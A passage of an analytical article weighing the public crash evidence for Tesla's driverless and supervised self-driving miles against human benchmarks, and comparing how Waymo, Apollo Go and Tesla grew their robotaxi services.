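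Tesla's own statements had weaknesses too. When Elluswamy cited 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" in July 2026, Tesla had already reported several driverless crashes, so the claim was true only if none of them counted as notable. A fleet with the human rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, the benchmark that Live in the Future uses, would also have about a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

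Tesla reported no injuries and no airbag deployments over 3.1 million driverless miles in its October 22 safety report, according to a DoNews brief written by an AI model. Human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over the same distance. At that rate, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 8,000, so the result would be highly significant by the test used for Waymo's first four crashes.

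The zero may be wrong, because Motorhead finds a driverless crash with a hospitalization in Tesla's federal reports for August and September, within the period the safety report covers. Counting it would raise the probability to about 1 in 800, still far below the usual threshold. Tesla may have excluded the crash under some definition, or the brief may have summarized the report badly. But the discrepancy matters because nobody outside Tesla has checked the other crashes, the mileage or the choice of benchmark. Tesla may already have a lower injury rate than human drivers, but its evidence is about as old as Waymo's was in late 2023 and less open to inspection.

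### Why supervised miles do not count

Tesla has far more data from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance software it sells to car owners. Tesla claims that these owners drive about 5 million miles per major collision (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Its benchmark for American drivers is 699,000 miles.

The published figure of one major collision every 5 million miles measures the software and the owner together, so it cannot show how safe the software would be alone. The figure would be the same if the software alone would cause a major collision every 500,000 miles and the owner prevented nine out of ten, or if it would cause one every 50,000 miles and the owner prevented 99 out of 100. Removing the driver would make the car slightly worse than Tesla's human benchmark in the first case and about 14 times worse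 in the second.

Owners also choose when to use the software, and can switch it off on a confusing street or in bad weather. Motorhead reports that 58% of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 figures were on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. A taxi has to go wherever its passenger wants within the service area. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison relies on assumptions about unreported crashes and about differences between its own data and the government's, but even if those were corrected, the figures would still be for cars with a human driver.

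### What the two companies' growth shows

| | Waymo | Apollo Go | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Varies by state | Strong city support in Wuhan | Easy in Texas, no paid driverless service in California |
| Cars | Costly, in limited supply | About $28,000 each | Its own mass production |
| Public crash evidence | Individual crashes, mileage and an outside study | Isolated company claims | Federal crash reports, and a company report since October 2026 |
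| Highest weekly rides | 500,000 or more | Just over 300,000 | About 70,000 to 130,000 (estimate) |

Apollo Go shows that a company can reach 300,000 rides a week without publishing a crash rate if the government lets it operate and people like the price. Tesla's growth supports the same conclusion, though less clearly and on a smaller scale, in states whose laws require little evidence. Riders in both places seem to have started riding without waiting for safety studies.

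Safety evidence may still have influenced how quickly companies expanded. Waymo's published record could explain why neither Baidu nor Tesla has overtaken it, but so could its longer experience. Baidu and Tesla may also have benefited from Waymo's results, if officials and riders took them as a sign that driverless cars in general could be safe. And both companies have internal crash data, which they presumably used to decide when to remove staff from the cars.

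Growth also does not show that a service is safe. Cruise won permission to charge for rides throughout San Francisco even though its cars crashed far more often than Waymo's.
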